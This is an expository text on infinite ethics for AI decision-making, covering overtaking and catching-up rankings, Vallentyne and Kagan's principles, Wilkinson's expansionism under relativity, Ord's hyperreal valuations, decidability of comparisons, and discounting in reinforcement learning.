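| All streams of 0s and 1s | They exist, but none is explicit | No |
| Computable streams of 0s and 1s | Some are explicit | No |
| Streams of 0s and 1s that eventually repeat | Some are explicit | Yes |

The conflicts between Pareto and the stronger fairness principles remain even for repeating streams. Sparse and Dense both repeat, and so do the streams in the proof that strong Pareto and permutation invariance rule out a complete ranking. The rule based on a and b has to violate permutation invariance, and does so by relying on the order of the locations.

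Probability also reintroduces the streams that have no finite description. Suppose an AI expects each future day to be good (1) or bad (0) depending on the toss of a fair coin. One sentence fully describes this gamble, but its possible results include every stream of 0s and 1s. To work out how likely one such future is to turn out at least as good as another, the AI needs a measurable ranking, and no complete ranking with strong Pareto and finite anonymity is measurable. Overtaking does allow a calculation, but it gives a probability of zero that either of two independent futures of this kind will turn out better than the other.

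## Comparing worlds by growing finite regions

Overtaking leaves many pairs of streams unranked, but unlike the complete rankings of all streams, it can be stated and applied. It belongs to a family of rules that add up the welfare in a finite part of each world, enlarge that part step by step, and check which world's total stays higher.

### Overtaking and catching up

Let L(n) be the lead of stream u over stream v after n locations:

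L(n) = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (uₙ − vₙ)

Under overtaking, u is better than v if L(n) > 0 for every n from some point on, and they are equally good if L(n) = 0 for every n from some point on. Catching up is a weaker test, under which u is at least as good as v if L(n) ≥ 0 for every n from some point on, and better if v is not also at least as good as u. Catching up therefore ranks every pair that overtaking ranks, and some others, such as x = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and y = 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The lead of x is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which never falls below zero and keeps returning to 1, so catching up ranks x higher.

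The table applies both rules to two pairs of immortal lives. Lives A and B come from Bostrom.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | … |
| Life B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | … |
| A's lead over B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | … |
| Life C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Life D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |
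| C's lead over D | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | … |

A is ahead from day 4 onwards, so both rules rank it above B. C's lead over D keeps changing sign, so neither rule ranks them.

Both rules depend on the order of the locations. Vallentyne (2001) points out in *Infinity in ethics* that running totals respect Pareto, but an infinite reordering can change which world ranks higher. Suppose that, compared with B, A loses 1 on every odd day and gains 2 on every even day, so A ranks higher. If the locations were people instead of days, we could list three people who lose 1 for each person who gains 2. A would then fall behind by 1 more with every four people, and B would rank higher. Goodman and Lederman add that sorting people by generation doesn't provide an order if a single generation contains infinitely many of them.

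### Vallentyne and Kagan's principles

In 1997 Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed four principles for comparing worlds, each of which ranks more pairs than the one before. The first is the Basic Idea, and the other three, SBI1, SBI2 and SBI3, strengthen it. All four apply only to worlds with the same locations.

| Principle | World V is better than world W if … | A pair it ranks | A pair it leaves unranked |
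|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Idea | V has more value in every finite set of locations | 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1, … | 2, 2, 2, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, … |
| SBI1 | we can enlarge any finite set until V has more value in it and in every larger finite set | 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 3, 1, 1, … | Lives A and B |
| SBI2 | we can enlarge any bounded region until V has more value in it and in every larger bounded region | Life A above life B | Recurring and Once (below) |
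| SBI3 | the same, but each region must grow by an equally wide band on every side | Recurring above Once | 2, 2, 2, …, …, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, …, …, 2, 1, 1 |

The Basic Idea doesn't rank 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 3, 1, 1, … because the second stream is better at location 2. SBI1 does, because the first stream has more total value in any finite set of three or more locations.

SBI1 can't rank lives A and B, because we can always enlarge a set of days by adding more odd days, on which B is better. SBI2 avoids this by allowing only unbroken stretches of days, and A has more welfare in every stretch of at least four days. SBI2 also works if both lives have no beginning or end. Overtaking can't compare those lives, because there is no first day to count from.

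With more than one dimension, the shape of the region matters too. In one of Vallentyne and Kagan's examples, people live at evenly spaced points along an infinite line. One world, Once, has a happy life at every point at time 0 and none at any other time. Another, Recurring, has a happy life at every point at times 1, 2, 3 and so on. Recurring looks far better, but SBI2 doesn't rank it higher, because a region can grow a long, thin arm along time 0 and include as many of Once's lives as we like. SBI3 rules out such arms. A circle of radius 10 around one of the lives at time 0 contains 21 happy lives in Once and 148 in Recurring, and the gap widens as the circle grows.

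Even SBI3 fails on the last pair in the table. Each world has a row of locations with no end, followed by a second row with no beginning. The first world is better by 1 at infinitely many locations and worse by 1 at only one, near the far end. But no bounded region around that location reaches the first row, so growing the region never brings the gains there into the comparison.

SBI2 and SBI3 need locations with what Vallentyne and Kagan call an "essential natural order". Without one, we can't tell whether a set of locations is an unbroken region. Times and places plausibly have such an order. Wilkinson explains why sorting people by height or name instead would fail. An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many people between 169 and 171 centimetres tall, so the first "region" around 170 centimetres would already have an infinite or undefined total. A finite region of space and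 time, by contrast, seems able to hold only a finite amount of pleasure or any other plausible good. For locations without a natural order, *Infinite Utilitarianism* (Lauwers and Vallentyne 2004) defends a strengthened version of one of Vallentyne and Kagan's principles and a weakened version of catching up.

### Expansionism

Expansionism compares worlds by the value inside regions of space and time that grow without limit. In Wilkinson's version, we choose a starting point P and draw a ball of radius r around it, in three dimensions of space and one of time. The lead of world V over world W is then

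L(P, r) = the sum of (value in V − value in W) over all positions within distance r of P

V is better than W if, for every starting point P, the lead stays above zero once r is large enough. They are equally good if, for every P, the lead stays at zero once r is large enough.

A simpler rule would use a single starting point. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, adds up value over cubes or spheres that grow around one origin, but concedes that physical space seems to have no privileged origin. Requiring the same ranking from every starting point avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves more worlds unranked. Suppose people live one light-year apart along a line, and everyone to the right of a certain planet gains 1 while everyone to the left loses 1. If we start three light-years to the right of the planet, the gains stay 6 ahead of the losses as the region grows. If we start three light-years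 to the left, the losses stay 6 ahead of the gains. The changed world is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the original.

Wilkinson's main argument for using positions is a case he calls Firing Line. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and you must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed. It seems clearly worse to let every second person die, and expansionism agrees, because any large enough ball contains more deaths in that outcome. But Pareto over persons, transitivity and qualitativeness together imply that the two outcomes are incomparable, by an argument like Askell's about Clement and Stormy. Wilkinson therefore gives up Pareto over persons but keeps strong Pareto and finite anonymity for positions in space and time.

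Wilkinson illustrates a drawback of expansionism with an infinite line dance. In one dance, every second position is pleasant. In the other, only every fourth position is, but the dancers change places so that each has exactly as good a time as in the first. Expansionism ranks the first dance higher, although nobody enjoys it more.

### Finite changes and averages

The strongest argument for these rules is that they preserve ordinary addition wherever it works. If two worlds have finite totals, the growing region eventually includes nearly all the value in both, so the world with the larger total ranks higher. If two infinite worlds differ at finitely many locations, the region eventually includes every difference, and from then on one world leads by the sum of those differences. A vaccine that saves a million people therefore produces a permanent lead of a million lives, however many other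 people exist. This removes infinitarian paralysis for acts with finite effects.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call the underlying principle Sum of Differences. It works like Goodman and Lederman's rule of adding up the differences in any order, but applies to any kind of location. Tarsney and Wilkinson know of only three proposals for infinite worlds that don't imply it, and all three violate Pareto for every kind of location. So an AI whose acts have only finite effects could largely ignore the disputes between the other proposals and reason as if the part of the world it can affect were all that existed.

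Averaging lacks this advantage. Bostrom considers ranking worlds by value density, the amount of good minus bad in a sphere relative to the sphere's size, as the sphere grows:

density = limit, as r grows, of (good within r of P − bad within r of P) / (volume within r of P)

The density is defined only if this limit exists and is the same for every P, so the world must be roughly uniform on large scales. Life A has a density of 2.5 per day and life B has a density of 2, so A is better. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies the equivalent for utility streams, the limit of (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n.

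Density gives each uniform world a number, which an AI can multiply by probabilities, whereas overtaking and expansionism only establish which of two worlds is better. But like other averages over an infinite world, density is unaffected by finite gains, so an AI that maximized it would have no reason to distribute the vaccine. Density also doesn't depend on size, so a small finite world can have the same density as an infinite one. And it is undefined for streams such as 4, 5, 6, 7, …, which grow without limit.

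### Changes that never end

Wilkinson wants a rule to rank any two outcomes that an actual agent might have to choose between, though not every possible pair of worlds. Basic expansionism fails this test in three ordinary-looking cases.

1. A family celebrates Christmas in the same house forever and considers moving. Measured from the old house, each Christmas there enters the growing ball slightly before the same Christmas at the new house. The new house's lead therefore keeps switching between −1 and 0. Measured from the new house, it switches between 1 and 0. The two futures are incomparable even if the family moves by a millimetre.
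2. A queen chooses between two dates, half a year apart, for a yearly festival that will continue forever. Each festival is worth 1, but waiting for the later date makes the first one worth 1.01. The later date's lead eventually alternates between −0.99 and 0.01.
3. Rita can finish an ethics paper, which will save some number of lives, or watch television. Either choice changes who meets whom and when, and so which children people conceive, with random effects on welfare that continue forever. As with streams filled in by tossing coins, her lead then returns to zero again and again, however many lives she saves.

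Wilkinson's solution, "expanded addition", also considers how large each lead is and how long it lasts. If we plot the lead against the radius, the area under the graph measures both. World V is better if, for every starting point, this area grows to infinity. The worlds are equally good if the area stays within fixed bounds.

This works well for the festival. The later date's area falls by 0.99 × ½ − 0.01 × ½ = 0.49 each year, so the earlier date is better. Delaying the festival by a full year would remove one celebration, so it is reasonable to count a half-year delay as losing half of one. The method also ranks lives C and D as equally good, because the area under C's lead stays between 0 and 1.

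It doesn't settle the other two cases, although Wilkinson believes it does. If the new house is a distance d from the old one, the Christmas in year n enters the ball about d²/2n later at the new house. These delays have an infinite total, not a finite one as Wilkinson says, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The area therefore falls to minus infinity when measured from the old house and rises to plus infinity when measured from the new one, so the futures remain incomparable. Dividing the area by the radius would fix this, because the area grows so slowly that the average lead approaches zero, and we could then call the futures equally good.

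Rita's case is harder because the area keeps changing sign. Wilkinson argues that it must go to plus or minus infinity, because the chance of finding it within any fixed range shrinks to zero. That chance does shrink, but the sign changes continue. After n random effects, the area's typical size is proportional to n^1.5, and it is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The lives Rita saves at the start contribute an amount proportional only to n, which is eventually too small to determine the sign. So expanded addition leaves her two futures incomparable with probability 1. An AI would constantly face this problem if its acts have such endless random effects. It might still have reason to save the lives, because the random effects cancel out in expectation, but that requires a rule for acting under uncertainty.

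### Moving planets closer together

Suppose happy planets, each worth 1, lie one light-year apart in an infinite line, and an AI can shrink every gap by 1%. Nobody on the planets would notice, but a ball with a radius of r light-years would now contain about 2.02r planets instead of 2r. If the AI has to destroy a million other happy planets to do this, the ball's total value is still higher than before for every r above about 50 million. Expansionism therefore counts the change as an improvement, however many planets the AI destroys, as long as the number is finite. Yet the change benefits nobody and kills everyone on the destroyed planets, so by Pareto over persons it makes the world worse.

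Wilkinson partly answers this objection. His rule agrees with Pareto over persons when only finitely many people change position, so the objection applies only to acts that move infinitely many people.

He also denies that the rule is unfair. Impartiality requires us to give equal weight to equally large groups, but there is more than one way to measure the size of an infinite group. Every second person in an infinite line can be paired one-to-one with every fifth person, so by that measure the two groups are equally large. The first group is larger if we measure how densely the people are spread, which is why letting every second person die seems worse than letting every fifth die.

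This defence works better for the verdict about Firing Line, where everyone stays in place, than for the one about the planets. If density measures the size of a group, moving people closer together makes the group larger, even though it contains the same people. Wilkinson himself calls this "a little strange" and prefers to measure groups of positions, which can't move. But then the rule improves the world by filling positions with value, and it is hard to see why that justifies harming the people on the destroyed planets. Bostrom raises a similar concern about an infinite hotel, where guests can swap rooms so that two rooms in every three have happy occupants instead of one in three. Under SBI2 this is an improvement, although nobody's welfare has changed. He grants that some theories could accept this as a minor concession, since finite cases are unaffected, but it would be a very large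 concession for an AI able to move infinitely many planets.

### The shape and speed of growth

Expansionists also have to decide what shape counts as growing equally in every direction, because cubes and spheres can give different results. If we replace the ball with a cube whose sides line up with space and time, and keep the starting point fixed, each later Christmas enters the cube at the same point in its growth at either house. The move would then be neutral even under basic expansionism. However, Wilkinson considers cubes somewhat arbitrary, and they don't help with the festival or with Rita.

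There is also no obvious rate for converting between distance and time. Suppose an AI can found one of two colonies. The home colony stays put and produces a happy life every year forever. The drifting colony moves away at 80% of the speed of light and produces a happy life every 0.9 years by clocks at home, so successive lives there are 0.72 light-years apart.

- If one light-year counts as much as one year, successive drifting lives are √(0.9² + 0.72²) ≈ 1.15 units apart, while home lives are 1 unit apart. The ball fills with home lives faster, so the home colony is better.
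- If four light-years count as much as one year, drifting lives are only √(0.9² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.92 units apart, so the drifting colony is better.

The speed of light gives a natural exchange rate, one light-year to one year, but this doesn't settle the matter. Under relativity, measurements of time and distance depend on the observer's velocity, and no experiment shows that one constant velocity is "at rest". People in the drifting colony can therefore regard themselves as stationary. By their own measurements, they have a happy life every 0.54 years, while lives in the home colony are 1.67 years and 1.33 light-years apart, or about 2.13 units. Using the same exchange rate, they would conclude that the drifting colony is better.

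In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson shows that this happens even when the AI only gives an existing civilization a slight velocity, without changing anyone's welfare. He rejects letting the verdict depend on the judge's velocity, because an AI could then make an outcome better just by speeding up. Requiring judges at every velocity to agree would leave such cases unranked.

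His solution replaces ordinary distance with a quantity on which all observers agree:

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt²

Here Δx, Δy and Δz are the differences in space between two events and Δt is the difference in time, in units that make the speed of light 1. The region around a starting point contains every event for which s², ignoring its sign, is below some limit. These regions stretch forever along light rays, so they can contain infinite value. But if the starting point lies in the AI's past, the AI can affect only a finite part of each region, and its options differ only in that part. One option is better than another if it has a permanent, finite lead as the regions grow from some starting point, and the other option has no such lead from any starting point.

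This method favours the drifting colony, which produces lives faster by its own clocks, and treats setting a civilization in motion as neutral. But Wilkinson acknowledges that this definition sometimes produces intransitive rankings, and he proposes to repair it with the area method, which has the difficulties described above. He expects the approach to work in most realistic curved spacetimes but doesn't prove it. In *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* (2023), Pivato instead proposes a form of averaging that gives the same result for observers at every position and velocity. But because it is an average, finite changes such as the vaccine don't affect it.

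### What people could settle

An AI cannot work out which regions to use from judgments about finite outcomes. If only finitely many locations have value, the total is the same whether the regions are balls, cubes or any other shape that grows to cover the whole world. It also doesn't matter how many years are treated as equal to one light-year when setting the regions' dimensions.

People's reactions to infinite cases could narrow the options. An AI could ask people whether letting every second person in an endless line die is worse than letting every fifth die, and whether it is worth destroying inhabited planets to bring others closer together. Most people would probably say yes to the first question, which supports counting by density, and no to the second, which supports Pareto over persons. Wilkinson's argument about Firing Line shows that no transitive ranking can satisfy both principles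 without giving up qualitativeness or restricting Pareto. The AI would need to learn which principle people would rather give up, and few people have considered that question.

People might also endorse general constraints, such as that an outcome's value shouldn't depend on how fast the judge is moving. That would exclude ordinary balls and cubes, but the AI would still need to know whether every starting point has to agree, or whether one is enough if no other disagrees, and whether a lead that never settles makes two worlds equally good or incomparable. Its designers could require all reasonable rules to agree before it ranks one world above another. This would make the verdicts less arbitrary, but the home and drifting colonies, for example, would probably become incomparable, and the designers would still have to decide which rules are reasonable.

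## Measuring worlds with infinite numbers

An AI that weighs small chances of large improvements against large chances of small ones needs more than the rankings that overtaking and expansionism provide. Ord proposes to measure infinite worlds with hyperreal numbers, which the mathematician Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. The hyperreals include the real numbers, infinite numbers larger than any of them, and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number.

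### Infinite numbers from sequences

Every infinite sequence of real numbers represents a hyperreal. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents the ordinary number 5, and 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω. Arithmetic works term by term, so ω + 1 is 2, 3, 4, … and 2ω is 2, 4, 6, …. The infinitesimal 1/ω is 1, 1/2, 1/3, ….

Different sequences can represent the same number, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. Two sequences are equal if they agree at a "large" set of places, and one is greater if its entries are greater at a large set of places. The large sets have to follow four rules:

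1. A set that leaves out only finitely many places is large.
2. A set that contains a large set is large.
3. The places that two large sets have in common form a large set.
4. For any set of places, either that set or the set of all remaining places is large, but not both.

So ω is greater than a million, because its entries exceed a million everywhere after the first million places.

A collection of large sets that obeys these rules is a free ultrafilter, the same device that completed the overtaking ranking by specifying which steps are decisive. The fourth rule lets us compare any two hyperreals. For example, if the odd places form a large set, 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, … equals 0. If the even places do, the values are swapped. The rules allow either answer. Many ultrafilters satisfy them, but nobody can write one down.

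In return, the hyperreals obey the usual laws of algebra. By the transfer principle, any statement that refers only to individual numbers, and not to sets of them, is true of the hyperreals if it is true of the reals. For example, adding 1 to a real number always gives a larger number, so ω + 1 is greater than ω, whereas adding 1 to an infinite cardinal leaves it unchanged.

### Valuing a stream

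Following a suggestion from Ord, Bostrom valued a stream by treating its sequence of running totals as a hyperreal. He found that treating the stream itself as a hyperreal brings back infinitarian paralysis, because streams that differ at only one place, such as 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, …, represent the same number. Ord credits the economist Marcus Pivato with independently proposing the running-totals method and exploring it rigorously. *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (Pivato 2008) uses it to rank all utility streams, including ones that grow exponentially, without discounting later generations.

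| Stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1, 4, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, … | 4, 9, 15, 22, … | (ω² + 7ω)/2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1, 3, 7, 15, … | 2^ω − 1 |

The hyperreal values register both the infinite differences that ordinary sums miss and the finite ones that long-run averages miss.

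The method satisfies strong Pareto. If one stream is better at location k and worse nowhere, then from k onwards its running total is ahead by at least the gain at k. This holds at all but finitely many locations, which form a large set, so the better stream has the higher value. Finite anonymity holds for a similar reason. A swap doesn't change the running total once it has passed the last location involved.

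Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't apply to hyperreal-valued functions, because it concerns only real-valued ones. Their proof shows that such a real-valued function would require more non-overlapping intervals than the real number line can contain, but the hyperreals can contain them all.

Like any rule that satisfies strong Pareto, the method violates full anonymity, a cost that Ord accepts in a summary of his paper.

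### When the ultrafilter decides

Suppose a world has welfare levels 1, −2, 3, −4, …. Its running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, …, so the total after n places is (n + 1)/2 if n is odd and −n/2 if n is even. If the odd places form a large set under the chosen ultrafilter, the world's value is ω/2 + 1/2. If the even places do, its value is −ω/2. The choice of ultrafilter therefore determines whether the world is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

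Ord considers two ways to handle such values. Leaving them undefined wastes information. Picking one ultrafilter gives every stream a value but relies on a choice that nobody can fully specify. He prefers a middle option, in which a claim is determinately true if it holds on every free ultrafilter, determinately false if it holds on none, and indeterminate otherwise. S is determinately infinite, and its size is determinately less than ω. Raising the value at one location by 7 determinately raises S by 7, but whether S is greater than zero is indeterminate. An AI following this approach could know that a vaccine improves the world by a million lives without knowing whether the world is good or bad overall.

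The choice of ultrafilter sometimes makes a much smaller difference. If x = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and y = 0, 1, 0, 1, …, then x is either 1 unit better than y or equally good, depending on the ultrafilter, so x is determinately at least as good as y but not determinately better. Bostrom compares 0, 0, 0, … with 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …, whose running total cycles through 1, −1 and 0. Depending on the ultrafilter, the second stream is better than the first, worse or equally good. He suggests that a supporter of hyperreals might welcome this, because people's intuitions about the pair are just as unclear.

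Ord also suggests averaging over the ultrafilters. If half of them count the odd places as large, the average value of S is 1/4, which matches several classical methods for summing divergent series. He hasn't found a satisfactory general definition of the average, but it is easy to define for streams that eventually repeat, because only the remainder when ω is divided by the length of the repeating block matters. If we give each remainder equal weight, x is worth ω/2 + 1/4 and y is worth ω/2 − 1/4. For any such stream, the average is aω + b, where a and b are the two numbers in the computable formula for repeating streams. An AI could therefore use these averages without an ultrafilter, but only for streams that eventually repeat.

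### The same ranking as overtaking

Under Ord's middle course, one stream is determinately better than another exactly when it overtakes the other. If a set leaves out infinitely many places, the set of omitted places is large on some free ultrafilter instead, so only sets that leave out finitely many places are large on every free ultrafilter. A stream is therefore determinately better exactly when its running total is ahead at all but finitely many places, which is the definition of overtaking. Ord accepts that overtaking is probably simpler for anyone who only wants a ranking.

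Hyperreals add information about differences and ratios. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilization with a finite supply of energy could live forever by hibernating for longer and longer periods between bursts of activity. On Ord's account, such a future may have a value of only about log ω, an infinitesimal fraction of ω. People usually assume it would be as valuable as a future without hibernation, since both contain infinitely many years of experience.

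Bostrom shows how to combine these numbers with probabilities. Act A leads to 1, 3, 1, 1, …, worth ω + 2. Act B has probability p of leading to 1, 1, 1, 1, …, worth ω, and otherwise leads to 1, 4, 1, 1, …, worth ω + 3. B's expected value is ω + 3 − 3p, so B is better if p is less than 1/3. A ranking of the three streams is not enough to find this threshold. But an AI could also find it without infinite numbers, by measuring each stream's difference from 1, 1, 1, … and comparing A's difference, 2, with B's expected difference, 3(1 − p).

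Ord has some sympathy for the objection that his method only restates facts about how running totals grow. He replies that people could say the same about π, which they could replace with an endless series of fractions, though this would make mathematics much more cumbersome. His reply is a good argument for the notation, but it provides no new evidence about which worlds are better.

The case for using expected hyperreal values also has a gap. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes continuity, which fails when one outcome is infinitely better than another. A reader asked Ord why anyone who rejects continuity should still maximize expected value. Ord answered that continuity is obviously false in these cases and that he assumes there is another justification, but he didn't give one.

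### What a delay costs

Suppose an AI can start a project today whose daily benefits will be 1, 2, 3, … forever. The running totals are 1, 3, 6, …, so the project is worth ω(ω + 1)/2. If the AI starts a day later, the daily benefits are 0, 1, 2, 3, …, the running totals are 0, 1, 3, …, and the project is worth ω(ω − 1)/2. The delay lowers the value by ω, although every benefit still arrives. An AI using these values would accept any finite loss to avoid the delay.

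Ord argues that any theory that satisfies Pareto must count the delay as a loss. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, 4, … by a day gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is the same stream we get by subtracting 1 from every day. Pareto requires us to call that stream worse, whether it came from a delay or a subtraction.

But this argument assumes that days are the locations. Suppose instead that the numbers are the lifetime welfare of successive people, and everybody is born a day later but has the same life. The stream is still 1, 2, 3, …, so the delay is no loss under Pareto over persons. Ord can't simply use people as the locations instead, because his method needs an order in which to add, and he doesn't see how to apply it to an unordered set of people.

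For other streams the loss is modest. Delaying 1, 1, 1, … by a day loses 1 unit, and delaying 1, 1/2, 1/4, … loses only the infinitesimal 2/2^ω. Maximizing undiscounted value can also lead to too much patience. Pivato finds what he calls a "Paradox of Eternal Deferral" in one version of his model of a growing economy. Deferral can go wrong, for example, when a stock of food doubles each day until people eat it. Waiting another day always looks better, but if people always wait, they never eat.

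### Starting points and units

For worlds spread out in space, the growing cubes and spheres that Ord uses still need a centre. Their shape matters less if the world is uniform. If the density of welfare is ρ, a cube gives 8ρω³ and a sphere gives (4/3)πρω³, but both become ρω³ when we divide by the volume of the same shape with a radius of 1.

Bostrom centres the sphere on the decision-maker but points out that some worlds contain regions with no preferred centre. Suppose the welfare levels along an endless line are …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. If we start at −1 and expand in both directions, the totals are −1, −3, −5, …, so the value is 1 − 2ω. If we start at 1, the totals are 1, 3, 5, …, so the value is 2ω − 1. An AI that used its own position as the centre could change its rating of this world from infinitely bad to infinitely good by moving two places.

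Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, argues that we should expect the choice of centre to matter once we stop measuring infinite collections by pairing their members, because changing the centre amounts to reordering all of space. This argument doesn't justify any particular centre, and Schmied admits that choosing the observer's position seems unprincipled.

Ord also lacks a principled reason for adding up to ω rather than to some other infinite number. He suggests that the choice may not matter, much as any platinum rod could have defined the metre. But a longer rod changes all measurements in proportion, whereas a different stopping point can change a total from positive to negative. If we add up to 2ω, we use only the running totals at even places, and 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals −ω on every ultrafilter. If we stop one place earlier, at 2ω − 1, it equals ω.

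Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) likewise notes that nothing determines which ultrafilter to use. If the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets) is true, every ultrafilter produces a number system with the same structure, but ω can still be odd in one and even in another.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss has made a similar complaint about infinitesimal probabilities. He thinks there is no rational reason to prefer one value to another. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) rejects the complaint. Its companion, *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020), proves that the rival probabilities Pruss constructs are all "external", which roughly means we can't build them place by place from ordinary ones. Excluding external objects may answer Pruss, but it doesn't help with S, because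 both possible values of S come from ordinary running totals.

Adding hyperreal sums together also causes problems. If every day contains infinitely many people and is worth ω, then adding over days suggests a total of ω². But a world whose days are worth 1, 3, 5, 7, … is also worth ω², since its running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, …, even though it is worse every day. Ord suggests adding over people and days together, in a region that grows in both directions, but this still makes the two worlds equally good.

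### Which values an AI could calculate

An AI can compare many useful values without an ultrafilter. When a formula such as n² + 3n gives the running total, the AI can store the value as ω² + 3ω and compare it with others by comparing the highest powers first. The argument about programs that never stop showed that no program can do something similar for every computable stream.

Comparing two streams can be difficult even when they follow simple rules. In a linear recurrence, each entry is a fixed combination of the previous few, as in the Fibonacci sequence, where each is the sum of the previous two. The recurrence's order is the number of previous entries it uses. If one stream's lead over another follows such a rule, the AI has to determine whether the lead eventually stays non-negative. Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for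 Linear Recurrence Sequences* that a fast method exists up to order 5, but that the general problem is open from order 6.

Leads of the form n(1 − cos nθ) − r sin nθ are troublesome when r is a small fraction and θ is an angle whose sine and cosine are fractions, such as 4/5 and 3/5. The first term almost vanishes whenever nθ is close to a whole number of turns, and the sign of the lead then depends on how close it is. A general method for order 6 would determine how well fractions can approximate such angles, a problem mathematicians currently consider out of reach. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) notes that the problem of determining the sign is also open for the wider class of recurrences whose coefficients change with n.

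For "simple" recurrences, whose characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots, a method exists at every order for deciding whether one plan eventually stays ahead of another. But it often gives no limit on how long the lead takes to become permanent, so an AI might prove that a plan eventually stays ahead without knowing whether this will take a year or a trillion years.

### Choices without evidence

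People's judgments about finite outcomes can't help an AI choose an ultrafilter, a centre or a stopping point, because every choice gives those outcomes the same ordinary totals. It would also be pointless to ask people directly whether ω is odd or even.

A principle of fairness may not settle the question. The AI could satisfy fixed-step anonymity, which allows reshuffling within blocks of a fixed length, by treating ω as divisible by every whole number. But ω would then be even, and the world 1, −2, 3, −4, … would be worth −ω/2. Adding a day at the start on which nothing good or bad happens gives 0, 1, −2, 3, −4, …, whose running totals at even places are 1, 2, 3, …. This world is worth ω/2, so adding the neutral day would have turned an infinitely bad world into an infinitely good one.

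## Keeping every total finite

An AI would not need an ultrafilter if no total could become infinite. Designers can prevent infinite totals by giving some locations less weight than others or by capping utility. They could also argue that infinite amounts of value never bear on a real decision. These approaches make the arithmetic much easier, but an AI that gets finite totals by changing what people value has not learned their values.

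### Discount factors in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. For tasks that may never end, the usual aim is to maximize the discounted sum

V = r₁ + d × r₂ + d² × r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor d is at least 0 and less than 1. If no reward is larger than R, then V cannot exceed R/(1 − d). With rewards of at most 1 and a d of 0.99, the most an AI can get is 100, and everything after step 459 adds less than 1.

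Sometimes the discount factor represents a belief about how long an agent will last rather than a preference for early rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a robot that somebody might shut down. If the chance of this is 1% after each step, the robot's expected reward without discounting equals its discounted reward with a d of 0.99.

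Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount "artificial" when nothing in the task corresponds to it. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that in some applications the discount factor is used only to help the algorithm, for instance by making sure that learning converges. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lowering the factor generally makes performance on complicated tasks much more stable, even when the real objective includes no discounting.

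Developers of language models usually don't discount. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set d to 1, which is safe because every answer ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that a factor of 1 helps the algorithm treat all the word fragments in an answer as parts of one action.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) used a discount factor, d, below 1 to make models reason more briefly. On mathematics problems this shortened the reasoning substantially without reducing accuracy, but d has to be close enough to 1. Suppose a model can be certain of the right answer after 300 steps, or have a 90% chance of it after 200. If d is 0.999, the model takes the extra 100 steps, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.905, which is more than 0.9. If d is 0.998,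 it stops at 200 steps, because 0.998¹⁰⁰ is only about 0.819. A discount added for convenience can therefore change which result an AI prefers. Designers cannot avoid this by setting d to 1 if the AI runs indefinitely, because with no last step its total reward may not be finite.

### Koopmans's case for discounting

The best-known argument for discounting welfare does not assume that later people matter less. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived impatience from general conditions on preferences over endless streams. One condition is stationarity (dropping a shared first entry doesn't change a ranking). Another is that a continuous numerical function represents the preferences. If trade-offs between periods are also independent of what happens in the other periods, the result is discounting by a constant factor. A simplified version of the argument has three steps:

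1. Because the trade-offs are independent, we can write a stream's value as a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + ….
2. By stationarity, the trade-off between periods 2 and 3 is the same as the one between periods 1 and 2, so w₃/w₂ = w₂/w₁. The same holds for every later pair, so each weight is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number d.
3. If d were 1 or more, the stream 1, 1, 1, … would have an infinite value. Every stream has to have a finite value, so d is less than 1.

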